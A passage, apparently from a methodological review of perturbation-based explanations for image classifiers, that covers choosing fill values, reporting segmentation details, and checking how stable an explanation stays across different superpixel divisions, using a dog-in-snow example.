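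They recommend testing the fill on the model and data before using it, and sometimes for a single image. White, for example, hides as much as black on average but would hide a dog in snow poorly. Their results and those of Blücher and colleagues show that such a test can detect a fill that hides too little. Neither study shows that choosing a fill this way helps explanations find planted evidence more often.

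Readers should also learn how the units work. For an image, a useful report would include the segmentation algorithm and its settings, the number of units, the fill, the number of queries and a picture of the units' borders. Readers could then repeat the explanation and see whether the ball and the snow were one unit. None of the user studies described earlier tested whether this information helps people interpret explanations more accurately.

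Sokol and Flach suggest measuring how stable an explanation is when the representation changes. One could extend this by repeating the explanation under several divisions and trusting mainly the results that persist. Only Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues have tested this, informally, by comparing maps from grids and superpixels by eye. The report should also state how many divisions were tried, because someone who tries ten and shows one can pick the most convenient answer.

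Agreement between divisions is weak evidence if they share a flaw. Explanations using default quickshift, SLIC and a coarse grid would usually all highlight the snow around the collie's ball. Agreement means more when the divisions are based on different principles, such as colour, a grid and hand-drawn regions. If a region persists across divisions, hiding it alone with two or three different fills is a quick further test that needs no surrogate.
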